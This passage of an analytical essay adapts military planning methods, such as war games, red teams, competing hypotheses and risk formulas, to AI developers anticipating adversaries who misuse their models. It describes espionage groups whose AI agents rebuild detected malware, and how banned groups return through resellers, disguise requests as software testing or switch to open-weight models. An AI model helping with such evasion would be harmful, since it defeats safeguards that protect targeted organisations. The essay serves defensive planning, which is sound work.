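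Armies are also predictable because they train thousands of officers to act alike. A staff may know that an enemy prefers to place its positions 1 to 1.5 kilometres apart, and can then adjust that distance for the terrain. Adversaries of AI developers don't publish manuals, but many of them use the same freely available attack frameworks, which lead them to follow similar steps. Recognising a framework helps a developer more with prediction than with attribution. If 50 groups use the same one, the developer can guess what any of them will do next without knowing which group it is watching.

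A developer is better off than an army because it has more control over the terrain. It decides who may open an account, what an agent may do unsupervised and how fast data can leave its servers, and it can change these rules. It also records much of what happens under them, so it can often check for a new indicator by searching last month's logs, whereas a staff officer has to send somebody out to look.

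This advantage has limits. An adversary can easily switch to a rival's model or an open-weight one, whereas an army that needs a particular bridge has to go to it. Adversaries can also test the safeguards before they begin, as the builders of the covert biology platform did. Honest customers, who vastly outnumber adversaries, also face every obstacle the developer adds.

The last difference is the number of opponents. The Department of the Army notes that irregular groups in one area may fight, ally with or avoid each other, and it tells staffs to develop separate courses of action for groups with different objectives. Three courses for each of the 45 campaigns listed earlier would make 135. At two working days per course, the analysis would take 270 working days, which is more than a year for one analyst. A large company could fund that work, but much of it might be out of date by the next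 model release. The company could save time by starting with the functions that campaigns share. Most campaigns need a supply of accounts, for instance, so a detector for linked accounts would help against them, although it wouldn't show which campaign the accounts belonged to.

The Army's advice to design the plan mainly around the most likely course is also less sound when there are many opponents. Suppose each of 20 espionage services independently has a 10 per cent chance of trying to steal a developer's model weights. The chance that at least one tries is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88 per cent. The developer should therefore expect an attempt, even though a commander facing only one such enemy could treat it as a contingency. The developer needs to divide its effort among the courses according to how many adversaries will probably take each one and how much harm they would do.

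### Fixation and mirror-imaging

Even with a single enemy, planners can become too attached to the course of action they expect. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), two of whom work for South Korea's defence ministry and its defence research agency, discuss this risk in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*. They warn that operational plans depend heavily on the enemy's anticipated course, so a wrong forecast can misdirect the whole plan. They propose using AI to make forecasts more accurate. That might make errors rarer, but plans would depend on the forecasts as much as before, and commanders might trust those forecasts more.

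Time pressure makes fixation worse. Staffs generally can't map every enemy course of action in detail, so they give most of their attention to the two they have singled out. The commander then plans around those two, and any evidence for a third means redoing the work.

Planners may also assume that the enemy thinks as they do, which analysts call *mirror-imaging*. This mistake is easy to make because staffs develop and test the enemy's courses of action in the same way as their own. A British officer who judged the options at Duffer's Drift by his own training would have ruled out the riverbed as unacceptable. The Department of the Army cautions that enemies approach problems differently, and that ordinary military terms can bias the analysis of irregular groups. Staffs may have to give up words such as "commander" and "reconnaissance" and devise new criteria for each group. Joint doctrine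 also warns against judging an enemy by American doctrine, and recommends red teams to challenge the staff's analysis and look for courses it has missed.

A developer could easily make the same mistake. Tiffany Saade reasonably doubted that a Chinese state group would choose an American model. But if Anthropic's attribution is right, a developer that relied on that reasoning before September 2025 would have ruled out the course of action that GTG-1002 took.

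A safeguard designed around one expected adversary may not stop others. Anthropic designed its biology classifier with novices in mind, so it mostly let through the experts in the venom and toxin cases. Focusing on novices may still have been a sensible use of limited effort.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, argued in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) that analysts tend to settle on the explanation that seems most likely and then look for evidence that supports it, without noticing that the same evidence would support other explanations. In his remedy, *analysis of competing hypotheses*, analysts first list all the reasonable explanations and then compare each piece of evidence with every one of them. They set aside evidence that fits all the explanations equally well. They provisionally favour the explanation with the least evidence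 against it, rather than the one with the most evidence for it. They then check whether this result depends on one or two doubtful pieces of evidence, and note which future events would change their minds.

Suppose a developer finds that a group of linked accounts has processed technical documents from five companies that supply an army. The accounts may belong to a state service reading stolen files, a criminal ring preparing to extort money, or a translation agency with five clients in the same industry. A military staff preparing for battle usually assumes there is an enemy, but Heuer's method allows for an innocent explanation.

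| Evidence | State service | Extortion ring | Translation agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The documents come from five army suppliers | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The accounts are active in office hours | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The accounts use stolen keys | Fits | Fits | Conflicts |
| The users want the documents ranked by military value | Fits | Fits | Conflicts |
| No supplier has received a ransom demand after three months | Fits | Conflicts | Fits |

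The analyst removes the first two rows, although they may have been what first alarmed the investigators. None of the remaining evidence conflicts with the state service being responsible, one item conflicts with the extortion ring, and two conflict with the agency. But an honest agency might have bought cheap access from a reseller without knowing that the keys were stolen. That would leave only one conflict for the agency, so the developer should find out who sold the access before it accuses anyone.

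Counting conflicts also leaves out how common each explanation is. Suppose that, among accounts that process such documents, honest agencies outnumber spies by 1,000 to 1, and that each of the two pieces of evidence that conflict with the agency explanation is 20 times as likely with spies as with an agency. If the two are independent, together they favour spies by 400 to 1. The chance that the users are spies rather than an agency is then 400 in 1,400, or about 29 per cent, even though the table favours spies. The developer therefore has to combine Heuer's table with an estimate of the base rate.

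Experimental support for analysis of competing hypotheses is weak. In 2018 David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami compared intelligence analysts who had just learned the method with others from the same cohort who had not. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their probability estimates were slightly less accurate. The method can't identify the true explanation if the analyst left it off the list. For a developer, its most reliable benefit is probably the written table, which shows colleagues that an innocent explanation was considered and what evidence counted against it.

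### What works without knowing intent

A developer can carry out the first two steps of intelligence preparation without knowing anything about attackers' intent, because those steps describe its own systems and surroundings. It can do part of the third step by working out what attackers with given resources could do, but it can't tell which methods they would prefer.

In the fourth step, the developer can test a course for feasibility, distinguishability and completeness without knowing the adversary's intent. Suitability requires an objective, but the developer can suppose one and ask whether the course would deliver the suppliers' designs to somebody who wanted them. Acceptability is harder to test because it depends on how much risk the adversary will tolerate. The choice of the most likely course also depends on that tolerance, and to make that choice the developer needs at least a record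 of what similar adversaries have done.

The most dangerous course is easier to identify, because its danger depends on how it would affect the developer's own plan. A developer that knows nothing about what the espionage service wants can still see that losing the weights would end its monitoring, and can watch for signs of an attempt. It may then learn something about intent from what it sees. For example, if the service had a chance to run automated intrusions but used the model only for reading, the developer would have some evidence that the service preferred to avoid attention.

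## War games, red teams and planning on assumptions

In a *war game*, a staff plays its plan against a colleague who acts as the enemy. This can teach the staff more about how the enemy would respond to the plan than listing the enemy's courses of action. The U.S. Army's *ATP 5-0.2-1* (2020), a guide for planning staffs, describes a game played in turns around a map. Each turn has an action by the attacker, a reaction by the other side, and a counteraction, in which the attacker goes back and adjusts its move in response. The leader of the game decides what happened, often with a calculator that compares the two sides' strength, and the next turn starts from the result.

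The intelligence officer plays the enemy commander and tries to win. Under one of the rules, colleagues should not get frustrated with an officer who does this well. William McCarty-Little, who brought war gaming to the US Naval War College in the 1880s, wanted "a live, vigorous enemy in the next room", according to CIMSEC's *Seven Reflections of a Red Commander*. The Marine Corps Association's *What if…?* similarly calls for an enemy with an independent will.

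A moderately trained staff playing this way needs 30 to 45 minutes to describe the starting positions, about as long for the first turn, and half an hour for each further turn. In three hours, it can play four or five turns of one plan, or at best one turn each of three plans.

When a staff war-games a defence, the enemy acts first and also responds to the defender's reaction. An AI developer is nearly always the defender. But the U.S. Army tells the intelligence officer not to improve the enemy's course of action during the game, since the game is meant to improve the friendly plan. A developer should drop this rule, because its adversaries improve their methods when it blocks them.

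### Tabletop exercises and red teams

In a *tabletop exercise*, people talk through what they would do in a scenario written beforehand. Army staffs do something similar when time is short, gathering a few senior officers around a map to discuss the plan. A developer could use one to find out whether anyone knows whom to call after model weights are stolen. The exercise can't show how an adversary would get round the response, because no participant is trying to do so.

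The term *red team* causes more confusion. In military planning, it usually means an independent group that challenges the staff's thinking or plays the enemy. The US services differ in how much they use the idea. According to *Maximize Your Returns*, an article published by the US Army War College, the Marine Corps' planning manual mentions red teaming 61 times and the Army's only 10.

In cybersecurity, a red team often imitates a particular adversary by using its known methods against a live organisation. Security staff call this *adversary emulation*, and the rehearsals against APT28 and APT29 that Ee and colleagues described are an example. AI developers also report red-teaming in their system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and safeguards. There it usually means that testers tried to make the model do something harmful. The developer can fix the weaknesses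 they find, but learns little about whether an adversary could keep a supply of accounts for two months, recover from a ban or make money.

A developer could test those things by giving a red team one of Zhang's resource profiles, a budget, an isolated network to attack and six weeks. The team would open its own accounts and start again whenever investigators banned them. The investigators shouldn't know when the exercise begins, or they will look harder than usual.

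### GTG-20006 over three turns

GTG-20006 is Anthropic's label for the Russian-linked espionage operation whose AI agents rebuilt its malware. Spies have traditionally used a set of tools until defenders learned to recognise it, then had to build another, so each detection delayed them. Anthropic reports that GTG-20006's agents also monitored for detection, and kept modifying a detected tool until the security product no longer recognised it. The group then put the tool back into use. People stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions.

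An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose defenders need five days to recognise a new tool and block it everywhere, and the group needs ten days to build a replacement by hand. The group then has a working tool for 5 days in every 15, or 33 per cent of the time. If agents cut the rebuilding time to one day, that share rises to 83 per cent. Halving the defenders' response time would then reduce it only to 71 per cent, whereas against a group rebuilding by hand it would reduce the share from 33 to 20 per cent.

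Anthropic has not published a timeline of its detections of the group, so the game below is also invented. Suppose a developer tested its model once before release by asking it to write a spying tool. The model refused, and the developer recorded a pass.

| Turn | Adversary's action | Defenders' reaction | Adversary's counteraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Has agents build a spying tool through many small, ordinary-looking tasks | A security firm recognises the tool and blocks it | Has the agents rebuild it until the firm's product misses it |
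| 2 | Uses the new version against more targets | The developer blocks requests to rebuild such tools and bans the accounts | Returns through a reseller and presents the work as software testing |
| 3 | Goes on rebuilding under the new story | The developer links the new accounts to the old ones and bans them too | Moves the rebuilding to an open-weight model and uses the closed one only to sort stolen mail |

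In the first turn, the group gains most from repairing its tool quickly, but the developer tested only whether the model would write one. The second turn begins after an account is blocked, which is usually when testers stop. The third turn could mislead the developer most, because the model would still pass the original test and requests to rebuild malware would almost stop, while the person playing the adversary knows that the campaign is still running.

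The developer can use the game to find a better response. The group still needs somebody to read what it steals, so investigators could look for accounts that sort mail from several unrelated organisations. They could also share what they know about the tool with other developers and security firms before the second ban, while the group is still using accounts that investigators can watch. However, the group may break into more networks while the developer delays the ban.

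Three turns are too few to show which side wins. Anthropic says only that capable adversaries can "at least in theory" get past new detections faster than defenders can produce them.

### Whether war games predict behaviour

A war game can expose a weakness in a plan even if the real enemy never exploits it. Predicting what the enemy will do is much harder. CIMSEC distinguishes analytic games, which produce findings for a sponsor, from games that educate players or give them experience. A good educational game doesn't have to forecast anything, but a sponsor may treat the outcome of an analytic game as a forecast.

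One game also shows only one of many possible sequences of events. If a real adversary would take an unexpected route one time in five, a single game has an 80 per cent chance of missing it, even with a perfectly realistic player. The chance that ten independent games all miss it is about 11 per cent. Few staffs have time to run ten, which is one reason people are interested in having AI play the enemy.

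*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a war game that George Mason University's National Security Institute ran in November 2025. Fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from twelve NATO countries played against ChatGPT 4.0, which took the role of Russia. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform, escorted by warships, anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. The NATO players had thirty minutes per turn to agree on a response by majority. The model had to produce one national decision per turn, taking into account Russia's goals, the influence of institutions such as the foreign ministry and the security services, and a penalty for escalation.

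When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coastguard vessels to block the way, protested to the UN Security Council and banned exports of Arctic crude oil. It also staged footage that made Norway look like the aggressor, and began underwater operations that Russia could deny. These actions split the NATO players between those who wanted to keep pressing and those who feared losing the public argument. The attachés recognised the mixture of legal claims, economic pressure and deniable action from real Russian behaviour.

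Four outside specialists on Russia thought the model was too rational. It never made a nuclear threat and never overreacted, while the real Russian leadership takes more risks and cares more about humiliation. The model also mistakenly based a safety zone around the platform on a maritime treaty that provides for no such zone, and offered Poland better terms on Russian liquefied gas, which Russia doesn't export there. Some participants felt it increased the pressure whatever NATO did. The instructions did let NATO's behaviour change the influence of each Russian institution, but only in steps of 0.1, which made little difference.

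These findings support the claim that an off-the-shelf model can challenge experienced officers for five turns, but they don't show that it can predict Russia's behaviour. The institute had no human team play the same role for comparison, and it relied on people who already knew how Russia had behaved to judge plausibility. The instructions also penalised escalation, which partly explains the model's realistic preference for pressure short of war. Wolfe gives the game's length as both a day in total and a day per turn, so it is hard to tell whether the pace was realistic. The report acknowledges that checking the accuracy of such behaviour is inherently difficult.

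A developer can check the accuracy of its war games more easily than an army can, because it has records of adversaries it has already caught. It could show a player the first half of a closed investigation, ask for the adversary's next move, and compare the answer with the logs. The player's answers should be more accurate than a simple guess, such as that a banned group always comes back with new accounts. If they aren't, the developer should use the games to find weaknesses and ignore their forecasts. Even a player who does well has been tested only on adversaries careless enough to get caught.

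### Centre of gravity analysis

Some planners try to find the one thing an enemy cannot do without, which the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz called the *centre of gravity*. Military Strategy Magazine describes it as the enemy's primary source of strength, which a force has to defeat to win, and notes that the United States, Britain, Australia, France, Israel and NATO all use the idea in their doctrine. In the 1990s Joe Strange, who taught at the US Marine Corps War College, made it easier to apply by asking what the centre of gravity enables the enemy to do, what it depends on, and which of those dependencies are vulnerable.

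| Strange's term | Meaning | Possible answer for GTG-20006 |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of gravity | The main source of strength | The automated system that rebuilds its tools |
| Critical capability | What that strength lets the enemy do | Replace a detected tool within a day or so |
| Critical requirements | What the capability depends on | A capable model, knowledge of which tools defenders have detected, servers, and people to refine the instructions |
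| Critical vulnerabilities | Requirements that a defender can attack | Access to the model through accounts that its developer can ban |

Bottleneck analysis finds the step that takes an adversary the most resources, whereas Strange's method looks for whatever the adversary would struggle to replace. Strange's method can also help with timing. American joint doctrine, as quoted by War on the Rocks, defines a *decisive point* as a place, event or function where action gives a commander a marked advantage. For GTG-20006, this might be the day after a security product detects its malware. A ban that day would leave the group without a working tool or the agents to rebuild it, while the same ban a week earlier would only have inconvenienced the group.

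Critics object that analysts rarely agree on where the centre of gravity is. A second analyst could say that GTG-20006's real strength is its operators, who could build the same system again with another model. A third might choose the state that wants the stolen information and would hire new operators. All three answers are defensible, because a source of strength usually has a source of its own and the method has no rule for where to stop. But the first leads to banning accounts, the second to prosecuting people, and the third to putting diplomatic pressure on a government. Armies have the same trouble with better-known enemies. In Military Strategy Magazine (2026), the historian Antulio Echevarria was still proposing centres of gravity for Russia and Ukraine about four years after the full-scale invasion.

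The method may also assume that adversaries are more unified than some of them are. A loose collective of extortionists with separate tools and interchangeable members may have no centre. Developers can still find the exercise useful if several analysts work separately and then compare their lists of requirements. The first two analysts disagree about the centre of GTG-20006, but both would list access to a capable model.

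### Planning on assumptions

War games and centre of gravity analysis both require somebody who knows the adversary fairly well. RAND developed *assumption-based planning* for the US Army at the end of the Cold War, when the Soviet collapse had made forecasts based on past trends unreliable. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, start from something planners can know, which is what their own plan takes for granted. The method has five steps:

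1. List the assumptions that matter, meaning those whose failure would force a significant change of plan.
2. Find the ones that a plausible event could break within the period the plan covers.
3. Choose *signposts*, or warning signs that an assumption is weakening.
4. Choose *shaping actions*, which help to keep the assumption true.
5. Choose *hedging actions*, which prepare for its failure.

Dewar's 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning* illustrates the last two steps with a dinner date. Taking an unreliable car to the garage beforehand is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's car is a hedge.

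The most dangerous assumptions are often the ones nobody has written down. When Dewar and colleagues examined a proposed Army doctrine, they found 23 assumptions, 8 of them unstated, including that American long-range weapons would continue to work against future enemies. Planners can look for such assumptions by asking, for each choice in a plan, what would have to be true for it to be the right one.

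They also needed events that might break the assumptions, so they asked a group of officers and analysts to imagine waking after thirty years asleep. Before guessing what the Army now did, each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world. People asked about whatever they thought might have changed, so the questions produced a list of possible changes without anyone having to predict one. A developer could run the same exercise with a sleep of eighteen months.

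Applied to a developer's plan against misuse, the method might produce a table like this:

| Assumption | Event that could break it | Signpost | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a tool puts it out of use | Agents rebuild tools automatically | New versions appear within a day of each detection | Look for what the adversary does with the tool, which changes less than its code |
| A banned group needs weeks to return | Resellers keep accounts ready for sale | Linked activity resumes within days | Keep investigators on the case after the ban |
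| Open-weight models are at least six months behind | Another company releases a much better one | An open-weight model nears the developer's danger threshold | Help likely victims repair their software early |
| Nobody else has the weights | An insider or supplier copies them | Possibly none | Prepare likely victims for a version without safeguards |

Few organisations can take every action at once, so Dewar and colleagues let an action wait if there will be enough warning to complete it before the assumption fails, or if it would work quickly after the failure even without warning. All other actions need attention now. If a developer expects two months' warning of a much better open-weight model, but hospitals need five months to repair their software, the developer should start helping them immediately. The case for acting early is even stronger with stolen weights, because a theft may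 come without warning.

A planner with little intelligence about its adversaries can do all this without estimating what any of them wants. For the first row of the table, the developer only has to know that automated rebuilding is possible, not which group will try it. The method has also been useful where the enemy was hard to study. *Comparing Alternative U.S. Counterterrorism Strategies*, by Lempert, Trujillo and colleagues, applied it to terrorism because strong emotions and deep uncertainty made rival strategies difficult to assess.

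But the method only improves an existing plan, so it is no use to a developer without one. It also depends on people noticing their own assumptions, which is hard for those who wrote the plan. Dewar recommends showing the list of assumptions to outsiders, who may see at once what is missing, but this helps only if the planners listen. His book begins with American officers in 1940 who dismissed out of hand a colleague's suggestion that Japan might attack a naval base in Hawaii from the air.

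Signposts are another weakness when the planner faces a thinking opponent. Dewar and colleagues want them to be unambiguous and hard to fake, but an adversary can fake or hide some of the signs in the table. A banned group that waits two months before returning would persuade the developer that bans work. A war game can help if the person playing the adversary sees the list of signposts and tries to defeat each one.

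It is also hard to show that the method works, since nobody can count the surprises it prevented. Dewar offers anecdotes instead, such as one from late 2000, when his team pointed out to a manufacturer that its plans assumed continued economic growth. The market fell before the company had finished considering the alternative. Dewar and colleagues had earlier judged the method a success because planners found it useful, but that is a weak test, since planners may like a method because it makes them feel thorough.

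The list of assumptions can also grow too long to handle. Dewar and colleagues suggest dropping the least risky ones, where risk is roughly an assumption's importance multiplied by its probability of failing. This requires the estimates that a planner with little intelligence about the adversary hoped to avoid. They also advise against dropping anything early, because Cold War planners could easily have dismissed the disappearance of the Soviet threat in Europe as too unlikely.

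## Ranking campaigns

War games and lists of assumptions help a developer improve its plan against a campaign, but they don't show which campaign to work on first. A developer with 45 campaigns on its list, and more that target the company itself, has too few staff to prepare for all of them at once. Analysts usually start by estimating each campaign's *expected loss*, the average harm it would do per year if conditions stayed the same for a very long time:

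expected loss = attempts per year × chance of success × loss per success

This formula gives an amount of harm that a developer can compare with the cost of preventing it, unlike Anthropic's additive score for banned accounts, which has no unit. The table applies the formula to the three example campaigns, using invented figures.

| Campaign | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Loss per success | Expected loss per year |
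|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud ring | 20 | 0.5 | $2 million | $20 million |
| State espionage | 2 | 0.3 | $200 million | $120 million |
| Biological weapon | 0.01 | 0.02 | $500 billion | $100 million |

Espionage ranks first and fraud last. But the expected loss for the biological campaign is based on one attempt per century, and nobody knows the real rate. At one attempt per decade, the expected loss would be $1 billion and the campaign would rank first, while at one per thousand years it would be $10 million and the campaign would rank last. The ranking therefore depends on the attempt rate, which is the input the developer knows least about. Even a small error in the rate could change the order, since the biological campaign overtakes espionage at one attempt every 83 years.

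Historical records can't determine a rate this low. If the true rate is one attempt per century, there is a 61 per cent chance of seeing none in 50 years. If it is one per thousand years, the chance is 95 per cent. If it is one per decade, the chance is less than 1 per cent, so 50 years without an attempt would be strong evidence against that rate but not the other two. The record would also cover a period when no adversary had a capable model.

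A developer this uncertain should use the average rate instead of the middle one. If it considers the three rates equally likely, the average is 0.037 attempts per year, and the expected loss is $370 million. When an estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the high possibility raises the average far more than the low one reduces it.

Expected loss also doesn't show how the harm is distributed over time. The fraud ring does about the same damage every year, while the biological campaign has a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe and otherwise does no harm. Someone who mainly wants to avoid catastrophes could accept every figure in the table and still rank the biological campaign first.

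### What a model adds and what a safeguard removes

Adversaries would do some of this harm without the developer's model. The *marginal risk* of a model is the expected loss with it minus the expected loss without it. Suppose that, without the model, the fraud ring could make only 5 attempts a year, the espionage service would succeed 20 per cent of the time instead of 30, and the small group would succeed 0.4 per cent of the time instead of 2. Suppose also that the developer has one possible safeguard against each campaign.

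| Campaign | Total risk | Without the model | Added by the model | Cost of safeguard | Risk removed | Removed per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud ring | $20m | $5m | $15m | $1m | $9m | $9 |
| State espionage | $120m | $80m | $40m | $10m | $30m | $3 |
| Biological weapon | $100m | $20m | $80m | $10m | $20m | $2 |

Espionage has the largest total risk, but the model adds the most to the biological risk, and the fraud safeguard removes the most risk per dollar. A government deciding how to protect its country should look at total risk. A developer deciding whether to release the model should look at how much risk the model adds. When dividing its safety budget, the developer should compare how much risk each safeguard removes per dollar, counting the work that honest users lose as part of the cost.

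The return on a safeguard can change as spending rises. If the first $5 million spent on biology removes $18 million of risk and the next $5 million removes only $2 million, the developer should probably stop after the first $5 million. For espionage monitoring, the first $5 million might remove $10 million of risk and the next $5 million might remove $20 million, because a team that doesn't work nights and weekends misses too much. Developers should therefore compare what the next few million dollars would achieve, rather than the average return on whole programmes.

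Marginal risk also depends on what the developer assumes an adversary would use instead of its model. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models. An adversary who lost access to one would switch to another, so each company could truthfully say that its own model adds almost nothing to the risk, even if the five together add $80 million. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry. To avoid this, a developer can report both how much risk its model adds when rivals' models are available and how much it would add if they were not.

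Ranking doesn't show when to stop spending. For that, a developer needs a risk tolerance, meaning a stated maximum probability and severity of harm that it will accept. All twelve developers assessed by Stelling and colleagues scored below 25 per cent on this, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. A developer without a stated tolerance still accepts some level of risk when it chooses its safeguards, but outsiders can't easily tell what that level is or notice when it rises.

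### SaferAI's models of cyberattack

Researchers led by SaferAI have tried to replace invented figures with estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The researchers combined RAND's classes of attacker with types of target and methods of attack, then discarded combinations that were unrealistic or redundant, or that seemed unlikely to benefit from AI. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the general procedure.

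Their formula is the one for expected loss, with attempts split into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes. In one scenario, gangs of about ten people break into small and medium-sized businesses through a flaw in a public web application, steal data, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom. The baseline describes a world where AI gives attackers no significant help:

10 gangs × 200 attacks a year × 6.4% success × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

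The success rate is the product of the chances of completing each of nine steps, such as getting in, gaining administrator rights and moving between machines. Each chance is estimated at between 50 and 90 per cent. The loss per attack is about $650,000 in recovery costs plus $165,000 in ransom, averaged over victims who pay and victims who don't.

Murray and colleagues checked whether these numbers were plausible. The numbers imply ransom income of about $210,000 a year per gang member, before costs. If everyone they thought worked in the trade brought in that much, ransoms would total about $600 million a year, fairly close to the $813 million that the analytics firm Chainalysis reported for 2024. This supports the ransom estimate but provides little evidence about recovery costs, which make up four-fifths of the loss.

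The researchers estimated the effect of AI using two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report flaws. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part. The experts saw a task and estimated each part of the formula, assuming attackers had a model that could solve it. They gave a best guess, a range and their confidence in that range, then revised their estimates after discussing their reasons in a workshop.

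The ransomware scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert, so the people assessed only that one. For all nine scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity experts, and a human expert looked for implausible answers. They then drew 100,000 random combinations from the estimates to get a distribution of yearly losses. These are the simulated experts' results for the ransomware scenario:

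| Attackers' AI | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Able to solve the hardest benchmark tasks used | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The upper end of the first range is about 200 times the lower end. Much of that width comes from uncertainty about the number of gangs, which runs from about 4 to 58, and the chance of success, which runs from 0.4 to 15 per cent. The most likely loss with the best AI of 2025 is almost the same as the baseline, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the baseline is a single multiplication.

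The human experts expected AI to increase losses by much more than the simulated experts did, sometimes by over ten times as much. The two groups mostly agreed about probabilities, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable model, which is inconsistent with the instructions, because they said that the model could also do every easier task.

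The best AI of 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. It lowered the expected loss in the other two, top-level state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, as happened to some extent in GTG-1002. But Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts had also narrowed the baseline's wide, lopsided ranges, which by itself lowers the average. The two results therefore don't establish that AI makes such attackers less dangerous.

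In the models, attackers have full use of the AI's dangerous abilities and defenders don't improve. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a term for the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards. A developer would need that term to compare safeguards. For example, if refusals and bans kept 60 per cent of gangs from getting useful help, they would remove about 60 per cent of the added risk, provided those gangs couldn't switch to another AI.

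Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but think the models can help with relative questions such as which risks to prioritise. Those comparisons also require care, because the simulated experts' errors differ between scenarios and can change how the scenarios rank. A more convincing benefit of specific numbers is that they help experts see where they disagree. Two people who both call ransomware a "severe" risk may discover that one expects 5 gangs and the other 50.

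According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers usually set capability thresholds rather than risk thresholds, because risk thresholds are hard to apply reliably when the estimates are so uncertain. The 200-fold range supports that caution. But Murray and colleagues point out that a developer who measures only capability can't tell how much its safeguards reduce the risk, or whether they reduce it enough.

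### Adversaries who respond to the ranking

Better data would narrow these ranges, but some critics reject the formula itself. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials set priorities for protecting infrastructure with a similar one:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Risk can be scored by multiplying threat (the probability of an attack), vulnerability (the chance that it succeeds), and consequence (the resulting harm). In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Louis Anthony Cox (2008) argued that this method can fail to direct money to where it would reduce risk most. He objected that the three terms are subjective and ambiguous, that they may depend on one another, and that the risks of separate targets can't simply be added up.

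The formula can be wrong when an attack's chance of success and the damage it does are related. In an invented case, an attack succeeds half the time on average and does $10 million of damage on average, so the formula gives $5 million per attempt. If half the attempts have a 90 per cent chance of doing $19 million of damage, and the other half have a 10 per cent chance of doing $1 million, the expected damage is actually $8.6 million per attempt. If the damage figures are swapped, so that the attempts most likely to succeed do only $1 million, it is $1.4 million. The formula gives $5 million in both cases because the averages are the same, so it could rank either campaign wrongly against one whose expected damage really is $5 million.

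Cox's main objection was that adversaries choose what to do after seeing the defences. Unlike an earthquake, an extortion gang can move to a hospital with weaker security. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give the example of a defender who ranks five attacks by likelihood. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they probably won't work. He chooses the third, so the defender's top two attacks never happen. If he instead picks whichever attack the defender thinks is most likely to succeed, any ranking comes true, even a random one.

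Keeping the ranking secret doesn't solve the problem, because attackers may know other things that the defender doesn't. Brown and Cox invented a record of past attacks by two methods:

| Attackers | Successes with method A | Successes with method B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

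Both kinds of attacker do better with method B. Method A looks four times as dangerous in the bottom row only because elite attackers have mostly used it. If a defender who sees only that row blocks method A, elite attackers will switch to method B and succeed almost twice as often. An AI developer could make this mistake by ranking techniques on how often they appear in successful attacks, without separating skilled users from beginners.

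The US National Research Council also criticised the government's methods in 2008, in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*. The department had used an event tree, a branching diagram with a probability at each step, including the terrorists' choices of pathogen and target. The council objected to treating those choices as chance events and found the mathematics needlessly complicated. It advised the department not to use the assessment in that form, and to model terrorists as intelligent adversaries who watch the defences and pursue their own goals.

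Barry Ezell and colleagues defended the probabilistic approach in 2010. They called expected consequences a useful first indicator of terrorism risk, and argued that all probabilities, whether of terrorism or storms, depend on current knowledge. An expert estimating the chance of an attack can account for terrorists watching the defences. Ezell and colleagues also thought no single method was likely to be enough, and Ezell complained that toy examples don't show whether the critics' alternatives would work on real problems.

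The defenders are right that an expert can put a probability on a deliberate choice, as a chess player might on an opponent's next move. But a single probability describes the risk under the present defences, and a planner needs to know how the risk would change under different ones. An expert could re-estimate the attack probabilities for every possible defence, but would then be doing much of what a game-theoretic model does. Brown and Cox have the better argument about toy examples, since one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim, but this doesn't show that their own method works for thousands of targets.

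The same objection applies to Murray and colleagues' models. They estimate each scenario separately, so if a new safeguard leads a gang to switch from ransomware to phishing, the estimate for phishing doesn't rise.

### A game with two targets

Cox's alternative is a two-level model, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*. The defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses the defence for which that response does the least harm. Game theorists call this an *attacker-defender game*.

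Brown and Cox describe two port cities, A and B. An attack on A has a 30 per cent chance of success and one on B has a 60 per cent chance, and either would kill a million people if nobody had prepared. The defender can afford to protect one city heavily, which reduces the deaths from a successful attack there to 100,000, or both cities lightly, which reduces them to 200,000 in each. Multiplying by the chance of success gives the expected deaths:

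| Defence | If the attacker chooses A | If the attacker chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Protect A heavily | 30,000 | 600,000 |
| Protect B heavily | 300,000 | 60,000 |
| Protect both lightly | 60,000 | 120,000 |

Light protection for both cities is the best defence against an attacker who can see the defences and wants to kill as many people as possible. The attacker's best choice is then B, with 120,000 expected deaths. If the defender protects B heavily, the attacker will choose A, with 300,000 expected deaths. A conventional analyst would predict an attack on B, where success is more likely, and protect it heavily. Light protection for both looks wasteful to anyone who expects that attack.

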